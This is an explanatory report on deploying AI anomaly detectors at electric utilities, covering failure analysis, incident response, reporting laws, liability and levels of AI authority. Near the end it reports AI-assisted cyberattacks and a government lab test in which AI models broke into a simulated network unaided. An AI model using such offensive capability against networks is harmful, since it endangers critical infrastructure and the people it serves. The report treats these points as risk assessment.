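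The blackout had other causes besides the bug. GE Energy (2004) objected to claims that its software had caused the blackout, and said the people monitoring the system still had access to accurate information. The task force also found that most of the system kept collecting valid data, and it faulted FirstEnergy for other failures.

The cause of the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage was easier to find. On 19 July, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published 18 days later, traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the software, one of which expected 21 inputs while the other supplied 20. Earlier tests had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. The July update required a specific value there, and the program tried to read past the end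 of the list of inputs.

CrowdStrike added checks on the number of inputs, both when it builds the software and when the software runs. It also confirmed that no other component of that type had the same mismatch, and it says the scenario is "now incapable of recurring." CrowdStrike conducted the investigation itself, though it also hired two outside firms to review the code. The faulty update contained detection rules, which CrowdStrike keeps separate from the AI models in the same product.

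### What a learned model lacks

In both cases, investigators could eventually identify the faulty instructions. The code in the utility's March model, however, does its multiplications and additions correctly. The fault is in the combined effect of thousands of weights, so an engineer could read every weight without finding an error.

Repairs to an AI model are also harder to verify. CrowdStrike's check works for any update with the wrong number of inputs, including future ones. Retraining the utility's model would change most of its weights at once, so the new version might catch the November attack but miss one that the old version would have caught. Shi and colleagues had a similar problem when they modified a detector. The change reduced its prediction error on normal data by 27.3%, but when they recalculated the baseline for the new model, its average precision, a measure of how well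 it ranks attacks above normal moments, fell from 0.573 to 0.452. With the old baseline, it rose to 0.593.

A developer with complete access to a model may still be unable to determine why it failed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that changes which had seemed beneficial individually "may have played a part" when combined. A utility has a better chance of explaining a failure in a detector such as an autoencoder for substations, which is far smaller than GPT-4o, because engineers can retrain it many times in an afternoon to test their theories.

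Failures in conventional software can be harder to reproduce than those in an AI detector. A saved autoencoder gives nearly the same score each time engineers rerun it on the same data, while GE's engineers had to distort their program's timing to see its bug at all.

### Whether a utility needs the exact cause

Utilities can't inspect the code of much of the software they already use. FirstEnergy relied on GE to find the 2003 bug, and CrowdStrike's customers relied on CrowdStrike, so dependence on a vendor is not unique to AI. But those vendors could find the cause of the failure in their code. The vendor of a learned detector may not be able to find out why it failed, particularly if the vendor has deleted the training data.

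Another reply is that finding a practical cause is enough. Knowing that the March update made the detector accept cold oil under a heavy load doesn't explain any of the model's weights, but it justifies going back to the previous version that evening. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) gives this view some support. Two researchers independently classified 150 failures of systems with several AI components, mostly by the connection between components where each failure began. They agreed closely and identified 23 types of failure. However, they included only incidents with a documented root cause, so the study can't show how often investigators fail to find one. Most of the cases also came from open-source projects, whose code anybody can read.

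Shared records would make practical causes easier to recognise, as they do in aviation, where investigators can compare an accident with many others. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent". They found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, and found that reporting frameworks differ in the information they collect about causes. The European Commission's templates start with the likely cause and leave the definitive one for the final report. For now, a utility that finds its detector treating cold oil as normal has no obvious way to learn whether other utilities have had the same failure.

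Safety engineers can deal with a fault that nobody can explain by replacing the part. If a relay malfunctions, a utility can install another and send the old one to the manufacturer. FirstEnergy had decided before the blackout to replace its control system, and CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that the company afterwards installed GE's fixes and sped up the replacement. CISA recommends that operators be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control.

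A model is harder to replace, because every copy has the same weights and will make the same mistake, so the substitute has to work differently. The utility could add a fixed rule that raises an alarm when the load has been above 1.0 for three hours and the oil is still below −1.0. This would have caught the November attack after three hours, whatever the network had learned, though an intruder who sent a slightly higher temperature would get past it. If the fault lies in the training data, for example because the vendor's cleaning step let the faulty probe's readings through, a new detector trained on the same data could learn the same mistake.

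## Responding to an incident and answering for it afterwards

Control-room staff may have only minutes to decide what to do about an alarm, and somebody has to answer for that decision months later. Some regulators want a report within an hour of the company concluding that it was attacked, but engineers can take weeks to work out why a model failed.

### One alarm, hour by hour

At 06:40 on a freezing Tuesday, the hypothetical utility's detector raises an alarm at one of its six medium-impact substations. The readings are the familiar load of 1.2, oil temperature of −1.8 (27°C) and voltage of 0.1. Operators in the control room see only the station's name, the time and the score, 2.61.

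The station's two transformers share a load of 60 megawatts. Either one can carry 50 megawatts for a couple of hours, so shutting one down means cutting off 10 megawatts, or about 8,000 homes. The station is old and has no automatic trip for hot oil.

| Time | What staff do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 06:40 | Nothing yet, because the alarm joins a queue | A score of 2.61 |
| 06:55 | Look up the trend in the historian | The oil reading fell from 54°C to 27°C in two minutes, which real oil cannot do |
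| 07:10 | Send a technician and decide whether to shut the transformer down | The probe is broken, or somebody is sending a false temperature |
| 08:00 | Read the gauge on the tank, then shut the transformer down | The oil is at 95°C and the cooling fans are off |
| 08:20 | Test the probe at its terminals | The probe is accurate, so the number changes on its way to the control room |
| 08:40 | Move 10 megawatts to a neighbouring substation | All 8,000 homes have power again |
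| 11:30 | Compare the remote terminal unit's settings with a saved copy | A vendor's maintenance account changed the temperature and fan settings at 06:38 |
| 14:00 | Call the vendor | None of its engineers had logged in |
| 20:00 | Reload the settings, replace the passwords and return the transformer to service | The same account had not changed anything at the other 39 substations |

Because the alarm comes with no reason, staff can't distinguish it from the other 57 or so that day. It waits 15 minutes, and they need another 15 to rule out a cold start and a false load reading. A note that the temperature contributed 2.25 of the 2.61 might have saved most of that half hour.

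It would not have helped with the next decision. At 07:10 the technician is 50 minutes away, and staff have to guess whether the transformer is overheating. Suppose that cutting off 8,000 homes until the technician arrives costs $100,000, and that losing the transformer costs $3 million. Shutting it down is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above

$$\frac{100{,}000}{3{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{30}$$

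Only about one alarm in 390 is real, but this one has survived some checks. If those checks dismiss 90% of false alarms, about 39 false ones remain for each real one, so the chance of an attack is one in 40 and staff should leave the transformer on. If the checks dismiss 95%, the chance is about one in 20 and staff should shut it down. The utility can know which figure is right only if it has recorded how staff resolved earlier alarms.

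From 08:00 onward, an explanation of the model would have made little difference. Staff needed a gauge, a test at the terminals and a saved copy of the settings to learn whether the probe was broken or somebody had falsified the reading. The lack of an explanation accounted for perhaps half an hour of the seven and a half hours it took to establish that this was an attack.

#### Containing the intruder

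Cutting the substation's link to the outside would stop an intruder, but it would also stop control-room staff from opening or closing its breakers, so somebody would have to drive there to do it. After the blackout of 28 April 2025, several Spanish distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely even once voltage had returned, and sending crews slowed the recovery, according to the Government of Spain's official report. In the example, disabling the vendor's account at 11:30 is a better choice because it shuts the intruder out without isolating the substation. Staff could not have done that at 07:10, when they had only a score.

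Recovery also has to include the detector. An intruder who can change the settings of a remote terminal unit may also have changed the detector's threshold or the data it receives. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to cover both attacks on AI systems and failures of those systems in their incident response plans. They also recommend that the detector's log entries carry a separate identity from any person's or machine's, so that investigators can tell the AI's actions from an intruder's.

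### How long it took to rule out a cyberattack in Spain

The example takes one working day because a single account had changed a few settings. The Iberian blackout shows how long the same question can take to answer across a whole grid. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33:30 on 28 April 2025, and many people suspected an attack. The official explanation doesn't involve AI detectors, but the investigators had the same task as any utility with an alarm it can't explain.

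| Date | Days after | Finding | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | 1 | No cybersecurity incident, as a preliminary conclusion | Red Eléctrica's own control centre |
| 14 May 2025 | 16 | No evidence of an attack | Red Eléctrica, the system operator |
| 16 June 2025 | 49 | No sign of an attack as the cause | Red Eléctrica, other companies' control centres and the generating plants examined |
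| 20 March 2026 | 326 | Many interacting technical factors | The whole event |

Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, ruled out a cyberattack within a day of the April 2025 blackout, and it was the company with the most to lose from a different answer. *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout* (Clark and Weise, 2025) quotes its head of system operation services, who limited the conclusion to the control centre. Spain's intelligence service and its infrastructure protection agency had worked with the company, according to Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out cyberattack and explains how the grid collapsed*, but the prime minister still wanted an independent inquiry. PV Tech's *Spanish Minister rules out cyberattack as reason for April's blackout* (2025) reports that two weeks later the energy minister told Congress there was no evidence that the operator had been a target.

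The government's committee needed seven weeks because its investigation was much broader. Its cybersecurity group sent six teams to control centres belonging to 14 companies. More than 75 people took part and collected about 133 gigabytes of data, including access records, firewall data, traffic captures and incident logs. They started with the 15 minutes before the collapse, then worked back through that day and the day before, going back no more than seven days. They also checked more than 1,000 public internet addresses against databases of known threats and weaknesses. A separate group studied the electrical side and, according to Modern Power Systems, made 770 requests for information and analysed 170 gigabytes of data.

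Much of the delay came from waiting for data. In early May the committee was still missing information from more than thirty parties, including control centres and generating companies, according to Crónica Económica. Companies supplied the data voluntarily. Many small plants share a connection to the grid through jointly owned companies, and some of the owners debated whether to cooperate at all. Some companies had no central store of logs, and others had one that lacked some of the records the investigators wanted.

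The conclusion is strong for the companies the teams visited but weaker elsewhere. For generating plants, the plan was to review documents and data rather than inspect systems on site. A seven-day window could also miss an intruder who had prepared earlier, and the attackers who opened breakers in Ukraine in 2015 had prepared months in advance. Reversemode's *A new Cyber-Physical Angle in Spain’s Blackout* (June 2025) analysed leaked data from thousands of solar inverters and argued that their part in the voltage swings deserved more study from a security angle. That is a reason to keep investigating inverters, but it isn't evidence of an attack. The later European inquiry attributed the collapse to oscillations, poor voltage control and a cascade of generator disconnections, according to a summary by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators.

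Detectors can help show that an incident was not a cyberattack. Where control centres had probes that monitor network traffic, the Spanish teams cited the absence of suspicious records as part of their evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate. If a detector that catches 90% of attacks raises no alert, the odds of an attack fall about tenfold, from, say, 1 in 20 to about 1 in 190. If nobody has measured how often the detector catches attacks on a real grid, the lack of an alert doesn't justify such a reduction.

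### The reporting clocks

Several laws require a first report long before an investigation like Spain's could finish. The table shows how five of them would apply to the substation example, although no single utility would face all five.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First report | Due in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-008 (North American grid) | The utility determines that an incident is reportable | 1 hour, or the end of the next calendar day for an attempt that failed | 15:00 on Tuesday |
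| CIRCIA (United States, not yet in force) | The company reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours, and 24 hours after any ransom payment | 11:30 on Friday |
| NIS2 (EU) | The company becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours | 08:20 on Wednesday, then 08:20 on Friday |
| SOCI Act (Australia) | The company becomes aware of a cyber incident that affects the asset | 12 hours if the impact on availability is significant, otherwise 72 hours | 02:00 on Wednesday, or 14:00 on Friday |
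| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider becomes aware that its high-risk AI has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No report, because the detector worked and the outage was brief |

The clocks start at different times because NIS2 and CIP-008 define an incident differently. NIS2 covers any event that compromises data or services, whether or not anybody meant harm, so its clock starts at 08:20, when staff learn that something is altering the reading. Under CIP-008, an incident has to be a malicious act or a suspicious event. The utility in the example decides that it has one at 14:00, when the vendor denies having logged in, and has until 15:00 to report. A missing explanation can therefore delay the start of the CIP-008 clock but not the NIS2 clock.

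The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will extend federal reporting well beyond the bulk grid. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Its text is not public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, lists which companies the rule covers and what reports must contain among the matters that companies could still raise with the White House. For now, CISA's own rules require only federal civilian agencies to report incidents to it, and others may do so voluntarily.

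One event can also require several reports. A US utility may have to report it under CIP-008 to both CISA and the industry's information-sharing centre, and again to the Energy Department on Form OE-417. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes a panel at which energy representatives complained about this overlap to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The panel had only two energy members, and neither spoke for cooperatives or city-owned utilities. Utilities can already use the Energy Department's form for their CIP-008 reports, which gives them some relief.

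Utilities rarely file reports under CIP-008, so the burden is easy to exaggerate. They filed 16 in the standard's first four years, and none described an incident that met the definition of reportable, as opposed to an attempt. That may mean that few attacks become reportable incidents, or that utilities don't notice them or read the definition narrowly. An AI detector could lead to more reports, but only if somebody decides which alarms count as suspicion. If the hypothetical utility counted every alarm, it would file more than 50 reports a day.

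### What to write when the detector gave only a score

The European and American rules allow a company to file a first report before it knows the cause. CIP-008 asks for the functional impact, the method of attack and the level of intrusion, as far as the utility knows them, with updates within seven days of learning more. The NIS2 early warning has to state whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. None of these items is an explanation of a model's output. At 15:00 on Tuesday, the utility could send this:

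> At 06:40 a monitoring system flagged abnormal readings at one medium-impact substation. A technician found that the reported oil temperature was false and the cooling fans were off. We disconnected about 8,000 homes for 40 minutes. Somebody had changed settings on one remote terminal unit at 06:38 through a vendor's maintenance account. We do not know how they got access, and we are still checking our other substations.

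The detector supplied only the time and place of the alarm, and the rest came from the technician, the historian and the access log. Without those records, the utility could have reported an outage and a false reading but no method of attack. CISA's new voluntary form would be harder to complete with only a detector's score. Mascellino notes that it records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes the observed activity using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

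NIS2 requires more detail in the final report, which is due within a month of the fuller notice and must include the type of threat or the root cause that probably triggered the incident. Spain's cybersecurity teams took longer than that to establish that there had been no attack. The directive allows for such delays by accepting a progress report while an incident is still going on. Under the AI Act, the vendor's report would have to address whether the AI contributed to the disruption, which the vendor may be unable to determine.

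An energy participant on the GAO panel described a conflict between rules that protect sensitive grid information and rules that require sending incident details to regulators. Ampyx Cyber suspects that the conflict involves CIP-011, because a useful report may contain network details that the standard protects. Before an incident, a utility that plans to attach a detector's input data to its report should settle whether the rules allow it.

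### Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose that on the same Tuesday the engineer on shift had closed the alarm at 06:55 as another false alarm. The transformer overheats and burns out, and 8,000 homes lose power for two days. Several parties could have to answer for that, including the integrator, which installed the detector and connected it to the plant.

| Party | What it may have to answer for | To whom | What limits its exposure |
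|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on shift | Closing the alarm without the checks in the procedure | Employer | Whether a workable procedure existed |
| Utility | Poor control of access, late reports, an avoidable outage | NERC and FERC, the state regulator, customers | Service terms that often exclude ordinary negligence |
| Vendor | A product that falls short of the contract, or a poorly guarded account | Utility, and injured people in the EU | Caps on damages in the contract |
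| Integrator | A wrongly scaled signal, or a remote login left open | Utility | Contract caps, and disputes over who specified the work |

The utility has the widest exposure. NERC's standards bind companies, so any fine goes to the utility even if a vendor lost the password. Penalties can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day, and in 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations. But a utility doesn't violate NERC CIP just because its detector missed something. A more likely violation here would be failing to control the maintenance account.

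Courts can also attribute a shift worker's conduct to the company. In 1981 New York's highest court upheld a verdict requiring Consolidated Edison to pay damages for gross negligence in the 1977 blackout. The evidence included that the system operator on duty failed to cut load in time.

#### Prudence reviews

For an American utility with shareholders, the largest sum at stake after an incident may depend on a prudence review, in which a state regulator decides whether the company acted reasonably given what it knew at the time. The regulator's decision determines whether customers or shareholders should pay for repairs such as a replacement transformer. City-owned utilities have no shareholders, so their customers usually pay either way.

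The regulator could judge the utility's conduct without understanding the neural network. It could ask how many alarms staff received, how long they had for each one, whether the utility had tested the detector on its own data and what the procedure required before anybody closed an alarm. Even though the engineer made a mistake, the utility would have a reasonable defence if it had a year of trial results and a rule that staff check the trend first, but not if it had relied on the vendor's brochure.

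Slate, Parisot and colleagues (2024), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence by Electric Utilities*, expect AI to change what regulators consider reasonable to demand of utilities. A regulator might criticise a utility today for relying on an untested detector, and in ten years criticise another for not having one. State regulators oversee local service while FERC oversees interstate transmission and wholesale sales, so both could review the same detector.

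#### Vendor contracts

Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at one or two years of fees. If the utility pays $200,000 a year for the detector and the failure costs $4 million, a one-year cap leaves it with at least $3.8 million of the loss. After the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of Delta's lawsuit to proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, so a cap doesn't always stop a customer from suing for more.

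A utility can negotiate terms that are more useful than a higher liability cap. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and that operators keep control over disabling AI features. They also advise defining the roles of everyone who builds, runs or uses the system, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. In the example, the utility and vendor would write down who guards the maintenance account and who approves a change to the threshold. Small utilities have little leverage over vendors, so they will carry more of the risk themselves.

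#### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

European law will soon make it easier for injured people, but not utilities, to sue vendors. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The defect can come from an update under the manufacturer's control, so a vendor could be liable for an unannounced change to its model.

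Under the directive, a product's opacity can also count against its vendor. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer may have to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, psychological damage, lost data or damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. The utility can't recover the cost of its transformer this way. A family hurt in a fire at the substation might have a claim, but one that only lost electricity for two days probably would not. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI, so a utility still depends on its contract and national law for other losses.

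### Why the person on shift may take the blame

People who work with an automated aid tend to rely on it too much, which researchers call automation bias. They may act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues gave some students an imperfect automated monitor. When the monitor missed an event, those students were much more likely to miss it than students who had no monitor.

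With the intrusion detector, the bigger danger is alert fatigue, which may be why the engineer closed the alarm at 06:55. Automation bias is more likely with the transformer-failure detector, whose alarms are right about two times in three. After a year of good warnings, staff may stop reading the gauges at stations where it has raised no alarm. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely too much on AI can overlook safety information that it missed and lose the skills to run equipment manually. They suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, much as the technician did at 08:00.

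When such a mistake becomes public, the person who made it is easy to identify. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame despite having had limited control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Early accounts still concentrated on the staff's mistakes.

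GE Energy's defence after the 2003 blackout slightly resembles the same pattern. The company said the people monitoring the system still had accurate information, which was partly true, but they had no warning that they needed to look for it.

Elish draws on a small number of accidents in which the pattern is clear, so her work shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. Her argument fits discipline, press coverage and ruined careers, which fall on individuals, better than it fits legal responsibility, which at utilities mostly rests with the company, as the Consolidated Edison case shows. Individuals are most at risk of being blamed where a company presents human review as its main safeguard. An engineer with ten minutes, a score and 57 other alarms in the queue can't provide much of a safeguard, but will be on record as the person who approved the decision.

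A utility can reduce this risk by giving staff authority that matches their responsibility. If the engineer on shift is accountable for closing an alarm, they should be able to order a site visit without asking permission, and they should be protected if the visit finds nothing. Staff who fear criticism for needless shutdowns but not for closed alarms will tend to close alarms.

### Whether an unexplained decision leaves nobody responsible

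Someone can be accountable for a model's decision even if nobody can explain it, though critics of opaque models sometimes argue otherwise. Utilities already take responsibility for relays that fail for unknown reasons, and they can do the same for a detector. A contract can require the vendor to pay for a missed attack whatever the cause, and product liability law makes a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and they don't make an exception for AI.

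Proving fault is harder. In the earlier case of the missed attack, the utility could not tell whether cold starts or a faulty probe had taught the model to accept cold oil. It might have a claim for breach of contract if the probe was to blame, but probably not if the cold starts were. A court that requires proof of carelessness would therefore probably reject the claim. This is a good reason for a utility to prefer contract terms that depend on results, such as a refund if the detector misses staged attacks in an annual test.

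Opaque models also make it harder to learn from a failure, but missing records can matter as much. The investigators of the Iberian blackout had no learned detector to interpret, but they could not explain some generator disconnections before the collapse because fault records were absent or inadequate, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Grid companies in Portugal and France supplied their data on time, but data from third parties in Spain was harder to collect.

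Fear of blame may partly explain why companies share so little. The European panel stated that its report did not aim to assign responsibility, as a Catalan engineers' report, EIC (2026), points out. The Spanish committee promised confidentiality but kept the option of passing information to authorities that could open proceedings. When it asked 67 companies for permission to publish their data, one agreed without conditions, nine asked for confidentiality or prior approval, and 57 sent no authorisation. A year after the blackout, the authorities had opened about fifty case files, according to APD's *Blackout of 28-A* (2026). If companies expect their logs to be used as evidence against them, they have a reason to keep fewer.

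Aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations from liability proceedings, and a utility can copy part of that arrangement internally. It can let staff report a wrongly closed alarm without punishment, unless they acted recklessly, and it can keep the detector's inputs, its scores and the reasons staff gave for each decision. After the burned-out transformer, those records would show whether the engineer ignored the procedure or followed one that nobody could carry out in ten minutes.

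## Deciding whether to wait, deploy in stages or let AI act

In the substation example, staff disabled the vendor's account almost five hours after the intruder used it. Software with permission to act could have disabled it within a minute of the alarm, but it could also have locked the vendor out on any of the days when the alarm was false. The harm from a detector's mistakes depends on what it is allowed to do, so a utility has more options than buying a detector or going without.

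### Five levels of authority

| Level | Benefit | Worst credible error | Evidence needed first | When to step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | No alarms to check and no new software near the plant | An intruder goes unnoticed for months | None | Review the decision on a fixed date |
| Shadow mode | Measures false alarms without risk to the plant | The detector flags a real intrusion and nobody looks | A copy of the data that leaves the plant network one way | New equipment changes the data, so the count starts again |
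| Read-only alerts | Staff learn of trouble sooner | Staff stop checking alarms, or shut down a healthy transformer | False alarms that staff can handle in every season, and success against staged attacks | Staff fail to clear the day's alarms for a week |
| Recommendations that a person approves | Staff choose a response faster | Staff approve a harmful step out of habit | A log of how staff resolved earlier alarms | Staff approve test recommendations that are wrong on purpose |
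| Automatic isolation | Stops an intruder in seconds | Software cuts off many substations at once | A long record of correct recommendations, and a tested way to undo each action | Any needless isolation, until staff know the cause |

Waiting has more drawbacks than it seems to. While lawmakers decide, the utility goes without the detector's benefit, and employees may turn to unapproved AI tools. Waiting makes sense for a company that has no list of the devices in its substations, because its staff couldn't tell whether an alarm concerned a device that belongs on the network. That company should make the list first.

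If the detector flags a real intrusion during a shadow-mode trial, the utility will be left with a record of a warning it ignored. One engineer could reduce that risk by reviewing the highest scores once a week.

A utility should also write down the pass mark before the trial starts, or the trial can drag on for years without a decision. Suppose staff can spare half an hour a day, enough to check three alarms at ten minutes each. With a 0.1% false-positive rate and alarms grouped into ten-minute runs, the detector would raise almost six false alarms a day across 40 substations and fail. At the six medium-impact substations alone, it would raise 0.9 a day and pass. The utility could therefore go live at those six and leave the other 34 in shadow mode.

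Human approval can become a formality, and a utility can test whether it has. Over a year, it could plant 20 wrong recommendations among the software's real ones and set the software to do nothing if staff approve them. If staff approve four, they are catching 80% of the software's mistakes, so software that is wrong 5% of the time would lead to a wrong action 1% of the time. If staff approve 16, wrong actions would occur 4% of the time, and the approval step adds very little protection.

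Operators can permanently keep different detectors at different levels of authority. The transformer-failure detector is correct about two-thirds of the time and gives staff days to check, so read-only alerts already provide most of its value and there is little reason to give it more authority.

### What the agencies advised in December 2025

The main official advice on this choice is the guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with seven other agencies, including the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). NSA (2025), another co-author, announced it on 3 December 2025. It has four principles:

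1. Understand AI, including how models fail, and train staff to check their output.
2. Decide whether AI suits the task, and settle what happens to the data and what the vendor must disclose.
3. Set up governance, with support from senior leaders, and test the system before it reaches the plant.
4. Build in oversight and fail-safes, so that people can spot a failing model and run the plant without it.

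The agencies want operators to ask whether an established tool would do the job before they consider AI. In the substation example, the utility could have used a fixed rule that raises an alarm whenever a vendor's account logs in outside an agreed maintenance window. That rule would have caught the intruder at 06:38 without a learned model. But fixed rules catch only what somebody thought of in advance, and this one would have missed an intruder who waited for the window.

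Shadow mode and read-only alerts fit the agencies' preference for sending data out of the plant with no standing connection back in. Automatic isolation, the top level, does not, because the software needs a way to send commands to the substation. Moving to that level therefore removes a protection, and an intruder who took over the AI system could use the same route.

The guidance warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before staff notice. It advises operators to limit such control unless a person is in the loop, and suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when that person steps in. If a system only makes recommendations, those can go through the utility's existing process for approving changes.

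Testing moves from simple simulations to realistic equipment outside the live plant, and only then to production. The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false positives with the base rate of real events, as in the calculation that gave one real alarm in 390. Operators should also set performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. The guidance doesn't specify numbers, so the hypothetical utility would have to choose its own, such as switching back after a week of more than three alarms a day.

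The agencies' advice to keep language models out of safety decisions would still let an assistant draft a recommendation for the engineer on shift.

The guidance is voluntary and works better as a checklist than as a way to reach a decision. It doesn't specify how much evidence an operator needs to move up a level, and it offers little on the drawbacks of going without AI. Its contributors include BP and five companies that sell security products (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks). The advice to try established tools first is more credible because it runs against some of the contributors' interests.

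The preference for human control predates the 2025 guidance. A November 2024 NERC white paper on real-time grid operations treated AI as an aid to control-room staff. The paper covered only the power grid, while the 2025 guidance applies to any operational technology.

### The case against waiting

Attackers began using AI agents much more widely after the agencies wrote their guidance. The NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers pair software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models. The software searches more exhaustively and works faster than people without such tools, and it costs little to run at scale.

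The size of the rise is unclear. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as recently as 3 November, experts had not seen an increase in exploitation to match the growing number of known weaknesses.

On 5 December the FBI said that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some at critical infrastructure organisations. The FBI named no victims and gave no incident count, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), and people still choose the targets and supervise the software.

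ThreatRoundup gives one number, for ARTEX, the tool at the centre of the FBI's warning. A search of internet crawl data from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 first appeared after GitHub, the code-sharing site, stopped hosting the tool. Some belong to researchers and authorised testers, so the figure measures the tool's spread rather than the number of attacks.

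Laboratory tests are better evidence of what the strongest models can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network with stronger controls than the institute's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The hypothetical utility needed more than seven hours just to establish that somebody had attacked one substation.

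The test has limits that matter to a utility. No security team was watching the network. An attentive one might have caught the model, but an unmonitored substation wouldn't have one either. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that the public version has. The target was a corporate network, so the result shows more about how an intruder might get into a utility's office network than about what would happen at a relay.

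More attacks also make each alarm more likely to be real. If the hypothetical utility had ten one-hour intrusions a year instead of one, its detector would raise 540 true alarms and the same 21,024 false ones, so still only one alarm in 40 would be real. The rise in attacks is therefore a good reason to monitor more substations, but not to accept a less accurate detector.

### What detection stopped in Poland

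On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team.

At the wind and solar farms, the attackers wrecked the remote terminal units that connect each site to the grid company. The grid company could no longer monitor or control the sites, but they kept generating electricity. CERT Polska found that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped.

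At the heat plant, the attackers spread a wiper, a program that destroys files, through the company's Windows network. Antivirus software did not recognise it, but a second security product detected it using canary files, decoys that trigger an alert when a program begins to change them. The product stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines where it was already running, and a modified version failed later that day. The product did not stop the attackers from overwriting parts of the disks on at least one server, which they started from a separate small operating system.

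This is good evidence that fast automatic action can prevent serious damage, but it only weakly supports AI detectors, because a canary file works without a model of normal behaviour. Nobody has a reason to edit one, so false alarms are unlikely.

The case for monitoring is stronger than the case for AI here. Months before the attack, security software at the heat plant flagged what looked like an attempt to steal passwords, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same intruders were responsible. At the energy farms with one make of controller, the attackers scanned the network and tried to log in on 25 December, four days before the attack. They had changed the settings on one type of operator's computer on 8 December. Read-only alerts could have given staff between four days and three weeks to react.

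In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack from the same campaign, on a smaller heat and power plant that supplies 50,000 residents. The intruders shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30 a.m. while the intruders were still inside the network, according to The Hacker News (2026), and customers lost neither heat nor power. Skilled operators limited the harm, which supports the agencies' concern that reliance on AI could erode manual skills.

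AI played at most a small part in these attacks. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function in a different wiper, which the attackers used against a manufacturer the same day. The function was meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

### Whether ordinary good practice would be enough

The best argument against rushing to adopt AI detectors comes from the NCSC. It found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that best practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attackers' AI tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier.

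The Polish incident largely supports this. Every affected wind and solar farm had a remote-access device that was exposed to the internet and did not require a second login factor. Many of the controllers still had their default passwords. A utility with $200,000 to spend would probably gain more from fixing these weaknesses at 40 substations than from a year's subscription to a detector.

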